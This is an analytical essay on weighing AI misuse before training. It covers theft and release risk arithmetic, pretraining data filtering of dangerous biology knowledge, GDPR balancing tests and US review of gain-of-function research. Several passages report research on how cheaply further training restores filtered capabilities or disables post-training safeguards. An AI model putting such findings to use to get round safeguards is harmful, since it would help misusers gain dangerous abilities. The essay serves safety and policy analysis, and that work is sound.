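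Firms sometimes delay releasing a model because they fear misuse. OpenAI, for example, withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 from February to November 2019. But GPT-2 cost a tiny fraction of what a leading model costs today, so this is weak evidence that a firm would delay a release with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

### How likely misusers are to get a usable model

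A simple formula combines these possibilities:

Chance that misusers get a usable model = P(stolen) + (1 − P(stolen)) × P(released) × P(safeguards fail)

Misusers can get the model through theft, whether or not Tarn releases it. If nobody steals it, they need Tarn to release it and the safeguards to fail. With invented figures, suppose the chance of theft is 2% and the chance of release is 90%. If Tarn hosts the model and its safeguards have a 10% chance of failing, the total chance that they can misuse the model is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 11%.

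| Tarn's choice | Theft | Release | Safeguards fail | Misusers get a usable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train and host | 2% | 90% | 10% | about 11% |
| Train and publish the weights | 2% | 90% | 80% | about 73% |
| Train but never release | 2% | 0% | – | 2% |
| Never train | 0% | 0% | – | 0% |

The real figures are very uncertain, and there are intermediate arrangements. Britain's ICO, for example, distinguishes three routes to release by how much control the developer keeps. The formula also doesn't give the chance of a disaster, because someone must still try to do harm and succeed. It suits biological weapons better than deepfakes, because somebody will almost certainly make a deepfake, so what matters is the number of victims.

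By the formula, only two of the 11 percentage points of danger under the hosted plan come from theft, which becomes possible once Tarn trains the model. The other nine depend on a release that Tarn has not yet approved. If Tarn could count on a later review to stop every release that would do more harm than good, any release that passed would be worthwhile despite the misuse, and theft would be the only way misuse could make training a mistake. If the review is unreliable, Tarn must also count against training any bad releases that the review would let through.

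This partly supports the release view, but how much depends on the release plan. Suppose the model turns out to be dangerous, and Tarn's review has an even chance of stopping a release that would otherwise go ahead. The chance of release falls from 90% to 45%. The chance that misusers get a usable model is then about 6% if Tarn plans to host the model, but still 37% if it plans to publish the weights. A firm that plans to publish therefore has much more reason to weigh misuse before training, unless it would be willing to host the model instead. AI companies write capability thresholds partly to make reviews like Tarn's harder to ignore.

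The 2% chance of theft can matter too. If a thief had a one in 100 chance of using the model to kill a million people, the expected toll from training it would be 200 deaths, even if Tarn never gave any customer access.

### Training a model without the dangerous knowledge

Tarn can train a model but leave some material out of the training data, so that a thief would get a model that never learned the dangerous biology.

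To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch with the same design but different training text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (its weights and other adjustable numbers) and processed 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model trained on unfiltered text. For the others, software flagged every document containing at least two terms common in papers on dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the total in the main phase of training and 9% in a final phase. A less strict version used a small AI classifier in the final phase to restore harmless documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

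The researchers then tested the models on questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. A model could score 46% on the original multiple-choice test by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and they showed no clear loss in unrelated subjects.

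The knowledge was also hard to put back. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on harmless text, in this case Wikipedia articles, didn't restore the knowledge either, but it quickly disabled one of the best safeguards added after training. This matters for Tarn's open plan because many honest users would adapt the model to their own work.

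A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding a second safeguard after training reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood every attack on the models. Their models were also weak for their size, and a test of facts can't measure whether someone could carry out a real-world attack.

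Developers have already used this method on Evo 2, a powerful model that predicts and writes DNA sequences instead of text. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training it on 9.3 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, from every major branch of life. Because they planned to publish the weights, they left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi. They kept viruses that infect bacteria.

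The exclusion had the intended effect. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the missing sequences, and its predictions about mutations in human viruses were unrelated to laboratory results. When the team prompted it to produce proteins from human viruses, the output was essentially random. But Brixi and colleagues warned that further training might get round the exclusion, and Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) found in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that it could restore some of the lost ability. Wei, Siegel and Henderson report in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that some of the ability had never disappeared, although they consider Evo 2's predictions too unreliable to weaponize easily.

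Nobody trained an unfiltered Evo 2, so we can't say exactly how much the exclusion achieved. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with smaller protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Larger models generally predicted the effects of mutations better. But on viral proteins, the filtered models gained only 36% as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones did, compared with 99% as much on other proteins. Most of the measured loss in performance came from one family of viruses, and the researchers trained each model only once.

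Other experiments suggest that filtering works better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they hid individual medical words and phrases during training, their largest model handled medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they deleted whole documents instead, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth.

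Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can still recognise questions it should refuse when the subject has been filtered from its training data. After the same refusal training, the model trained with individual words hidden refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more of the other questions. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

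### How long the ignorance lasts

All of these experiments used models far smaller than today's leading systems. The results on durability are also less encouraging than the figure of 10,000 steps may suggest. Maiwald and colleagues could restore their largest model's performance on viral proteins with less than $80 of computing. They estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text to train on.

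Getting that text may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the relatively harmless data and questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. Most protein sequences, however, are public, so filtering alone protects a published protein model rather poorly. Maiwald and colleagues suggest also controlling access to the models or to the most sensitive data. The governance article *The time window before biological AI spreads* says that secret data creates another problem, because outsiders can't easily judge what a model might be able to do after training on data that a company or state keeps to itself.

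Developers may be able to make filtered-out knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and then, at intervals during training, adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting such text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much further training on medical papers to match an unfiltered model as one that had only been filtered. The $80 figure comes from a different kind of model, but twenty times that would still be only $1,600, which might discourage a curious teenager but not an organised group.

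Even imperfect filtering of training data reduces the risk from a stolen model, which deployment controls cannot do. Suppose Tarn filters its data, and whoever gets the model has only a 50% chance of restoring the missing biology knowledge. All the figures in the table then halve, to about 36% for published weights, 5% for the hosted service and 1% for a model Tarn never releases. Filtering users' requests could not reduce the 1% figure, because someone who steals the model can run it without sending requests to Tarn.

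### What legitimate users lose

People who fight dangerous viruses are among those who most need knowledge of them. Black and colleagues warn that limiting a model's abilities with viruses may slow vaccine design during an epidemic, when speed matters most. They also note that attackers can tolerate failure better than doctors can, because a failed vaccine does more harm than a failed germ. A filter that makes a model less accurate without disabling it could therefore hinder vaccine researchers more than it hinders attackers.

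Removing a model's knowledge of one subject can also weaken it in related subjects. Rathi and Radford's models became slightly worse at biology after losing medical knowledge, although their scores in other sciences and the humanities stayed about the same. Tarn wants to sell its model to biologists, so even a slight loss in biology would make it less useful to its main customers.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to reserve the knowledge for people who need it. They added small modules to a language model and trained it so that most of what it learned from certain subjects went into those modules. One model with 800 million parameters had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching off a module removed the related ability about as well as leaving that subject's data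 out of training, and the rest of the model worked almost normally. A single training run could replace five separately filtered models, with a fifth as much training. The researchers tested only limited attempts to restore the abilities, and they expect that a better-equipped attacker could recover part of them.

Tarn could use this method to switch on virology only for laboratories whose identity it had checked. It could also publish the model without that module, but a small laboratory that relied on the published version would then lack the virology capability. Someone could still steal the complete model from Tarn's servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest an arrangement that would reduce this risk, in which a company hosts a filtered model and gives it access to a separate library of sensitive papers only when it is serving trusted users. Someone who stole only the weights would not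 get the library.

Filtering also gives developers power over what everyone else can learn from a model. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same methods can suppress any information that someone in power dislikes. Anyone who edits a public dataset can also influence other companies' models without those companies knowing. This is a reason for Tarn to publish the categories it removes, even if it can't publish the material. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result.

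### Why filtering suits rare knowledge

The successful filtering experiments targeted specialised facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for such facts because a model learns them from a small share of its training documents and can't easily work them out from the rest. Filtering has done much less to prevent models from using toxic language or complying with harmful requests. In some earlier experiments, models trained without toxic text were easier to manipulate, perhaps because they had learned less about what to avoid. Bengio and colleagues also find that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow kinds of behaviour.

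Filtering the training data is a poor way to control misuse of a general skill such as coding. A programmer who repairs a security flaw and a criminal who exploits it both need to understand how the program works, and a model learns this from millions of ordinary programs. Tarn could leave out papers on hacking, but a model that still writes excellent code might find many flaws anyway. To prevent that, Tarn would have to remove so much code that the model would no longer be useful to programmers.

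Models can also learn skills from very little text. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some French from phrases in a few of its English training documents. A filter that misses one document in a hundred may still remove most details of a rare laboratory method, but it will hardly affect a skill that appears throughout the training data.

Tarn's deepfake problem falls between these cases. Leaving out pornography is already common practice. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed sexual content and personal data but left filters for other specific harms until later. For image models, it is harder to decide what to leave out. In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight image model, after strictly filtering its training pictures for adult content. The filter also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and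 users complained that the model drew people badly. Two weeks later the company released a new version with a looser filter. A model that draws people well enough for a fashion designer has learned a good deal about bodies, and if Tarn publishes it, users can train it further on the missing pictures themselves.

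## How data protection law weighs misuse against training

Because Tarn's training data will include personal data, the GDPR applies to Tarn even before it has a model. According to *The lawful basis for web scraping to train generative AI models*, the response by the ICO, the British regulator, to its 2024 consultation, consent and four other legal grounds are unlikely to fit training on data scraped from the web. Consent is a poor fit because the developer has no contact with the people whose data it uses and might have to retrain the model, at great expense, whenever someone withdrew. In practice, that leaves legitimate interests as the legal ground.

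To rely on legitimate interest as its legal basis, Tarn must have a legitimate interest, need the data to pursue it, and pass the balancing test. The EDPB expects companies to make and document this assessment at the outset. If expected misuse counts in the assessment, Tarn has to consider it before training anything.

### A lawful interest and a need for the data

According to *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority CNIL, a commercial interest is legitimate if it is lawful and the use of data is necessary and proportionate. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) cites developing a conversational assistant as an example of a legitimate interest.

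Misuse can rule out a project at this point only if it is the project's purpose. The CNIL says that an interest cannot be legitimate if nobody could legally deploy the resulting system, and the EDPB cites the AI Act's prohibited practices among the laws relevant to whether an interest is lawful. Those practices now include supplying systems built to make sexual deepfakes. A firm that trained a model for that purpose should therefore fail at this point, however large its market. Tarn passes because it wants to sell a general model.

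Tarn must also describe its interest precisely, which is difficult when a model has thousands of uses. The CNIL suggests that the developer of a general model should at least state whether its aim is commercial, public or scientific, and whether the model is for its own use or for others. An aim as broad as "providing new services to its users" carries less weight later, because nobody can tell what benefits to expect. The ICO adds that developers should give evidence that their models benefit society instead of assuming that anything innovative is good for people.

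Next, Tarn must show that it needs the personal data and that no less intrusive method would work. If it could achieve its aim with a model that uses no personal data, it isn't allowed to use any. The ICO initially thought that most generative AI required scraped data. It changed its position after publishers and others described licensing as an alternative, and now expects developers to explain why they can't use another source.

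Misuse hardly matters to this condition, because a method counts as "less intrusive" if it interferes less with people's data, even if the resulting model may be just as dangerous. For example, Tarn could replace photographs of real people with computer-generated ones. That would avoid using those people's data, but the model would still learn what bodies look like, and a customer could still use it to make a fake nude image of a colleague.

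### Where misuse enters the balance

Many kinds of benefit and harm can count in the balancing test. Tarn can include how the model will benefit its own business, its users and society. The CNIL gives the example of a company that builds a system to detect fraudulent property listings. The company's commercial interest weighs more because the public also wants less fraud.

Tarn must weigh these benefits against the effects on data subjects. The EDPB says that these effects depend on the nature of the data, the context in which the company uses it, and the possible "further consequences". Data about someone's finances or location is more sensitive than a restaurant review. Scraping is a concern because it collects data about so many people indiscriminately. Misuse is one of the further consequences. The EDPB's list of rights that AI may endanger includes the safety of individuals where someone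 uses a model "with malicious intent".

Tarn must then estimate how likely and how severe these consequences are. The EDPB says that authorities judging likelihood may consider whether the company has taken measures "to avoid a potential misuse of the AI model". Its examples of harmful practices with generative AI are making deepfakes, running chatbots for disinformation, phishing or other fraud, and using AI to manipulate people.

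Good safeguards therefore make expected misuse count for less. Suppose Tarn expects 2,000 deepfake victims without better filters, and better filters would stop nine attempts in ten. If Tarn can show that the filters will work, it has to justify 200 expected victims instead of 2,000. This falls between the training view and the controls view, because expected misuse counts against training, but only to the extent that later controls are likely to miss it.

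Nobody has set how many victims a given benefit can outweigh, so a national authority would have to decide whether 200 victims is too many. The authority might also ignore misuse, since the EDPB says only that an authority "may" consider the safeguards. Its opinion guides data protection authorities but doesn't bind courts.

Tarn could also argue that deepfakes have nothing to do with training. The EDPB accepts that development and deployment can be separate activities, each with its own assessment. It also distinguishes people whose data helped train a model from people whose data the model handles later. If a customer uploads a photograph of a colleague, the model handles the colleague's data, but she may not appear in the training data. On this reading, her interests matter when Tarn launches its service, as the release view holds, and not when it trains the model.

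This argument would also exclude most of the benefits from the weighing, because doctors and designers gain nothing from the model until they can use it. If Tarn justifies its use of people's data by the good that users will do later, it can hardly leave out later misuse.

### The French examples

The CNIL rejects the separation of training from use. It says developers must consider certain risks of use "at the training stage", because these risks are systemic and developers have to plan the safeguards while designing the system. It mentions fake pornographic pictures of real people, identity theft, disinformation, incitement to violence and threats to people's safety from malicious use.

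In one of the CNIL's examples, someone takes an open-source model that sorts images into categories and uses it to classify people by their sexual orientation. This reuse counts against the model's developer because it may expose people to discrimination or violence. It also counts against the developer because the CNIL says the people whose data trained the model could not have expected it, and reasonable expectations are a separate factor in the balance.

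People's expectations are an unreliable guide to how much misuse should count, however. After the Grok scandal, anyone who posts a photograph knows that a stranger might use AI to undress the person in it. If knowing about an abuse made it "expected", the most notorious abuses would count least against a developer. The CNIL partly avoids this problem by treating the information people have received as only one indicator of what they can expect. A better answer is that people can predict an abuse without accepting it, and that the harm to them counts whether or not they predicted it.

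Another of the CNIL's examples is an image generator that would probably fail the balancing test. Its developer collects pictures indiscriminately from many websites, without excluding sensitive ones such as pornographic sites. It does nothing to stop the model from memorising pictures, and it describes its purpose only as "the provision of new services". These are all faults in how the developer handles data or describes its purpose. The CNIL doesn't mention here what customers might do with the generator, although it discusses fake pornography elsewhere in the guidance.

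The developer could correct all these faults and still sell a model that makes fake nude images of strangers. Leaving pornographic sites out of the training data would give some protection, but only as a side effect of careful data handling, and with the same limits as any other filter for adult content.

The CNIL also describes a text generator that would generally pass. Its developer uses only material that people have clearly made public, respects copyright, and limits how much the model memorises and repeats. The developer also helps people exercise their rights, names its sources in a public privacy policy, and restricts problematic output "through technical or contractual measures".

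The word "or" matters for Tarn's open plan, under which Tarn can't filter requests but can attach a licence that forbids deepfakes. If a licence is enough, almost any developer can satisfy this part of the example with a page of legal text that an anonymous abuser can ignore. The CNIL recommends stronger measures for general-purpose systems, including watermarking the output and leaving out functions that could lead to illegal uses. A watermark would help a victim prove that a picture was fake, but it wouldn't stop anyone from making it.

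### Hosting, selling access and publishing weights

Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is stricter about safeguards that exist only on paper. In its original 2024 analysis, the ICO considered how much a developer can do about misuse under each of three ways of bringing a model to market.

If Tarn runs the model on its own platform, the ICO expects it to have complete control over how people use it. Tarn should assess the risks during development, keep monitoring after launch and take steps to reduce harm. If Tarn instead lets other companies build products that send requests to its machines through a programming interface, it can still block dangerous requests, filter the answers, monitor use and restrict use by contract. If it publishes the weights, it may be unable to restrict or even see what customers do.

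Publishing its model weakens Tarn's case in the balancing test, because Tarn can do less to prevent harm and has more trouble proving the benefits it relies on. A firm that hosts its model can show that thousands of biologists use it each week. If the firm publishes the model as a file instead, it knows how many people downloaded it but not whether they use it for research or harassment. The ICO therefore tells developers to be particularly careful with the balancing test when they lack meaningful control over use.

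The CNIL is more favourable to openness. If the developer has sufficient safeguards, it counts developing an open-source model as a possible benefit in itself, because outsiders can study the model, find its biases and build on it. Both regulators have a point. Small laboratories do gain from published weights, even if Tarn cannot count how many, but sufficient safeguards are hardest to provide when the weights are published.

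Some respondents to the ICO's consultation, particularly from industry, argued that licences and terms of use would protect people from the misuse of open models. The ICO replied that a developer who relies on such terms must show that the terms contain data protection requirements and must make sure that users comply. Respondents also suggested many technical safeguards, but apart from theoretical ideas and early demonstrations, the 93 responses did not give the ICO enough verifiable evidence to judge whether those safeguards worked.

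This puts the burden of proof on the developer. If Tarn says that its filters will stop nine deepfakes in ten, it needs tests to support the figure. If its licence forbids deepfakes but Tarn cannot enforce it, the assessment should give the licence no weight and still count all 2,000 expected victims. Tarn therefore has to settle its release plan before it can finish the assessment. If it later switches from hosting the model to publishing it, it can no longer rely on the safeguards that justified the training.

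British law has changed since the ICO published this analysis. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced a short list of "recognised" interests that need no balancing test. The list included preventing crime and responding to emergencies, but not training AI.

### What courts and regulators have done

Data protection authorities have intervened in training, but mainly over the data used. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to court to stop the social network X from training Grok on European users' public posts. X agreed to suspend its use of the posts and made the commitment permanent in September. On September 4, the day the case ended, the Commission asked the EDPB for the guidance that became Opinion 28/2024.

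The dispute was about the posts used to train Grok and the rights of the people who wrote them. Sixteen months later, people used Grok to produce millions of sexualised images. Removing some posts from the training data could not have prevented this, since users supplied the photographs. To prevent it through data protection law, an authority would have had to examine what Grok could do and who would have access to it.

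The best-known court ruling went in favour of training. In 2025 Meta planned to train its AI on public posts by its adult users in Europe. A consumer organisation from the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia sought an injunction, and the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused it on May 23. BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR* explains the court's reasoning.

The court found that Meta had a clear interest in offering a conversational assistant. The interest was real and present because Meta meant to begin training immediately. On necessity, the court accepted Meta's argument that using anonymised data or other alternatives would make the product worse. This is a generous standard, since almost any developer can say that more data would improve its model.

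In weighing the interests, the court reasoned that the posts were already public, so using them would not expose anyone to further harm from disclosure. It recognised that AI models carry some risks for people's rights, but counted it in Meta's favour that the company removed identifying details and let users opt out. Users could have expected the training from June 2024, when Meta announced its plans. Using older posts was harder to justify, but the users who wrote them could still object or make them private. People who appeared in other users' posts could do neither, but the court thought that the interference with their rights was slight and that they were unlikely to suffer any specific disadvantage.

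The court also gave weight to one of the AI Act's aims, making the EU a leader in trustworthy AI, and held that forbidding the training would fundamentally undermine it. As BDK Advokati presents it, the balance was lopsided because the court credited Meta's training with benefits that depended on future products but relied on safeguards that protected people only as sources of data. Removing a woman's name from her posts, for example, does not stop anyone from using the finished assistant to write her a phishing email.

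A regulator can act on misuse more easily when a service is built for it. In October 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company behind Clothoff, an app that made fake nude pictures, to stop processing the data of users in Italy. But the order concerned a finished app and the photographs people uploaded to it. The Irish and German disputes did concern the training of general models, and expected misuse did not decide their outcome.

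### Deleting a model

According to the EDPB, an authority that finds a breach may fine the developer, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the part of the dataset that it used unlawfully. If that is not possible, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or even the model. The order must be proportionate, and the authority may consider the gravity of the breach, the risk to data subjects, the amount of data, and whether a remedy is technically and financially feasible. It may also accept a milder solution, such as retraining.

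The threat of deletion gives Tarn a reason to take the balancing test seriously before training. By the earlier figures, a finished model would earn Tarn $600 million. If a careless assessment adds five percentage points to the chance of a deletion order, the expected loss is 5% of $600 million, or $30 million, which would pay for a lot of filtering and testing.

However, the threat may be weaker than it looks. An authority that considers financial feasibility will hesitate to destroy something so expensive, just as Tarn's own managers would. The remedy is also much less useful once the weights are public, because other people's copies will remain. The EDPB expects companies that use those copies to check where the model's data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. A company with a reputation to lose may then drop the model, but a deepfake site probably won't.

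The EDPB also makes an exception for anonymous models. A model is anonymous if there is only an insignificant chance that anyone could extract personal data from it or obtain such data by asking it questions. If the developer can demonstrate this with documents and tests, the GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, as long as that involves no other personal data. Unlawful training then doesn't make it unlawful to run the model, although an authority can still take action over the original breach.

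This makes sense if the aim is to protect the people in the training data. If the model retains nothing about them, using it does not interfere with their data again. But anonymity doesn't prevent misuse. Suppose Tarn's model can't reproduce any photograph from its training data. A customer can still upload a picture of a colleague and ask for a nude version. The GDPR applies to Tarn's handling of that picture as a new activity, and the EDPB says earlier illegality should not affect whether that activity is lawful. A developer therefore gains a great deal of legal safety by preventing memorisation, whether or not it prevents abuse.

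### Whom the balance protects

Article 6(1)(f) requires weighing Tarn's interests against those of the data subjects, who are a different group from the model's potential victims. For deepfakes the two groups overlap, and the harm is the kind that data protection law exists to prevent. The victim is identifiable, someone has used her picture against her wishes, and she may lose her privacy and reputation.

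Data protection law is poorly suited to assessing the risk of a biological attack, because it weighs harm to data subjects, the people whose data is used. A lawyer could argue that many of the people killed would be data subjects, since a large web scrape includes data about a large share of the population, and could note that the EDPB mentions physical safety and malicious use. But suppose an attack killed a million people, half of whom appeared in Tarn's training data. On this argument, the law would count 500,000 deaths and ignore the others, although the model was equally dangerous to everyone.

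The connection between the attack and personal data is also too weak. A victim's old forum posts contributed nothing to the attack. The scientific papers on viruses might have, but not because they contained personal data. If Tarn deleted every author's name from those papers, the model would learn the same methods, but there would no longer be a data protection objection to using the papers.

The CNIL goes beyond the wording of the Article when it tells developers to consider serious ethical risks to "society as a whole". The advice is sensible, but an authority would struggle to enforce it if the only people at risk were outside the developer's training data, because the Article concerns the rights of data subjects.

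The test does not apply to a developer that uses no personal data. The protein models in the filtering experiments learned from amino acid sequences, which contain no information about identifiable people when they come from a virus. A company could therefore train such a model to design dangerous viruses without having to consider the GDPR. A shop that trains a chatbot on old customer conversations, however, must assess its interest, its need for the data and the effect on each group of people involved.

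The same gap exists for images. The CNIL notes that a system can produce false material about real people even if its developer never trained it on personal data. A developer might train a system only on generated faces and photographs of paid models who agreed to this use, and customers could still upload photographs of strangers. Data protection law would then apply to the service, but it would not have addressed the training.

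Data subjects also have a right to object under Article 21, but it has the same mismatch. A teacher who fears deepfakes can ask Tarn not to use her photographs, and Tarn must then stop unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override her interests. If she succeeds, the model can't memorise her pictures. But a pupil can still upload a photograph of her, so her objection gives her almost no protection against deepfakes. Only a filter or a restriction on the model's capabilities would help.

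The GDPR shows that the law can require a company to consider misuse before training and to give it less weight only where safeguards work. But the presence of personal data triggers this requirement, and that has little to do with how dangerous a model is.

### The proposed article on AI

The EU may soon change how the test applies to AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Article 88c of the GDPR, in the same group of reforms that led to the ban on sexual-image systems. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* explains that the article would recognise developing and operating AI as a potential legitimate interest. Companies would still have to show necessity and pass a balancing test. They would also have to limit the data they use, be transparent, and give people an unconditional right to object, whereas the present Article 21 sometimes lets a company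 refuse an objection.

Supporters mainly want legal certainty. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the legal ground has hindered AI development in Europe. It also argues that the article would confirm that companies don't always need consent for large-scale training. The legal commentary *Digital Omnibus* (2026) predicts little practical change, because companies can already rely on legitimate interests and would still have to assess the risks in each case.

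In February 2026 the EU's data protection bodies supported the proposal on condition that safeguards were in place, according to Agence Europe (2026). But the member states, who negotiate in the Council of the EU, rejected the new article in a draft dated April 15. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* points out that removing it would have left companies and authorities relying, as they already do, on the general rule and the EDPB's guidance.

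Tar and Newman's *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* (2026) reported that a draft of May 21 contained new wording on legitimate interests. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) still described a Council text without the Commission's legal basis for AI. Much of what remained of the Commission's data protection reforms had moved into non-binding recitals and future EDPB guidance.

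In the autumn, a leaked draft from Ireland, which was chairing the Council, brought back a full article, numbered 88bis. In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), ETUCE, which represents European education unions, complained that the draft omitted the Commission's safeguards on children, data minimisation, transparency and the right to object. The member states agreed on their position on October 21. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it.

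Observers disagree about what the agreed article would do. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads it as confirming that developers may rely on Article 6(1)(f), with the balancing test intact. He says safeguards and the right to object would apply to all processing for AI, whatever its legal ground. The privacy organisation noyb thinks this balancing would largely disappear. It argues in *AI* (2026) that the law would automatically assume an overriding interest whenever a company used personal data in the context of AI, and that the safeguards in the text merely refer to duties companies already have.

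Neither the right to object nor a general duty to take technical and organisational measures is aimed specifically at misuse, so whether misuse counts would depend on which reading of the law is correct. If a developer's legitimate interest in training must still be balanced against people's rights, authorities can go on using the EDPB's factors, including deepfakes and phishing. If that interest prevails automatically, expected misuse would no longer count against training under the GDPR, and victims would have to rely on other rules, such as the ban on sexual-image systems.

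Cornelißen's reading seems closer to how the provision would work, because Article 6(1)(f) contains the balancing test. But the test could still come to favor developers. ETUCE warns that singling out AI in the GDPR could create a presumption that it has great value to society. The Cologne court gave Meta's interest extra weight because of general aims in the AI Act, and a GDPR article written specifically for AI would give the next court a stronger reason to do the same. Tarn would then need a smaller benefit to justify the same number of expected victims.

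The European Parliament has not yet taken a position. In June, negotiators from two of its committees produced a joint draft. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that it largely kept safeguards for people's rights that an earlier draft had proposed. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) records that EU leaders called for agreement on the whole package before the end of 2026. Rudl, however, does not expect Parliament to settle its position until February 2027, and negotiations with the Council and the Commission will follow. If Tarn starts collecting data before those negotiations finish, it must apply the current test.

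## How review of dangerous biological research decides what may be done

Unlike data protection law, which starts from the use of personal data, government review of biological research starts from the danger. In the United States, scientists who want federal money for certain experiments must first consider what could happen if the results escaped from the laboratory or reached someone who wanted to do harm. The government built this system over more than a decade, after a case in which serious debate about misuse began only when the work was finished.

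### The bird flu experiments of 2011

The influenza virus H5N1 mainly infects birds. By 2011 it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread easily between people. Both had money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They worked with ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. Fouchier's team altered the virus and passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread through the air between animals in separate cages. Kawaoka's team got a similar result with a hybrid of H5N1 and the flu strain that caused the 2009 pandemic.

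The dispute began when the teams tried to publish. In December 2011 a panel that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* print the conclusions but leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. Supporters of full publication replied that health officials needed those details to watch for the same mutations in wild birds. Opponents feared that a hostile laboratory could use the papers as instructions. The panel changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, though it approved Fouchier's paper by only 12 votes to six. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

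Flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to stop such experiments. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they resumed about a year later, shortly before the government published new rules for work on H5N1 and other dangerous agents.

By the time the panel met, the viruses existed and several people had read the papers. The panel could only recommend publishing or withholding the details, and withholding them would have hindered health officials as well as attackers. Reviewers who saw the proposals at the start could have suggested a safer experiment. Tarn would be in the panel's position if it considered misuse only after finishing a model.

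### Four policies in twelve years

The first general American policy, in March 2012, required federal agencies to review projects that involved both one of 15 listed dangerous agents and toxins and one of seven listed kinds of experiment, such as making an agent more contagious. A second policy, in 2014, gave universities and other research institutions a similar duty.

In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the White House also paused funding for some experiments. According to Scientific American's *Make the Pause on Risky Pathogen Research Permanent*, the pause covered work that made influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more contagious or virulent. Such work is usually called gain-of-function research, because the microbe gains an ability. Officials expected to deliberate for a year but took three years.

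The third policy, in 2017, let funding resume. According to Reason (2025), a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) first had to compare the risks and benefits of the most dangerous experiments and consider whether a safer method could answer the same question. But the panel saw only the projects that funding agencies sent it, and by 2020 it had reviewed just two. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) report that critics complained the reviews took place largely in secret and ignored research that the US government didn't fund.

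In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) replaced all three policies with one. The new policy covered more experiments than before, although Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that it was narrower than a proposal from the previous year.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace it within 120 days and told agencies to suspend funding for work that might be dangerous. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear which rules governed such research in the meantime. The replacement came on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

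### What the 2026 policy covers

The new policy bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines as research that is capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences" and that aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes. This table illustrates each outcome.

| Outcome | Illustration |
|---|---|
| The agent becomes more harmful | A flu strain that kills more of the people it infects |
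| Immunity or vaccination protects less well | A measles virus that vaccinated people can catch |
| The agent resists treatment or escapes detection | Bacteria that survive the usual antibiotics |
| The agent becomes hardier or spreads more easily | A virus that begins to spread through the air |
| The agent infects different species or tissues | A bird virus that infects people |
| People, animals or plants become more susceptible | A crop that loses its resistance to a fungus |
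| An extinct or eradicated agent exists again | The flu virus of 1918 |

The first outcome includes creating "mirror" organisms, whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, such organisms could in theory threaten all life on Earth, but scientists disagree about whether to ban the work yet.

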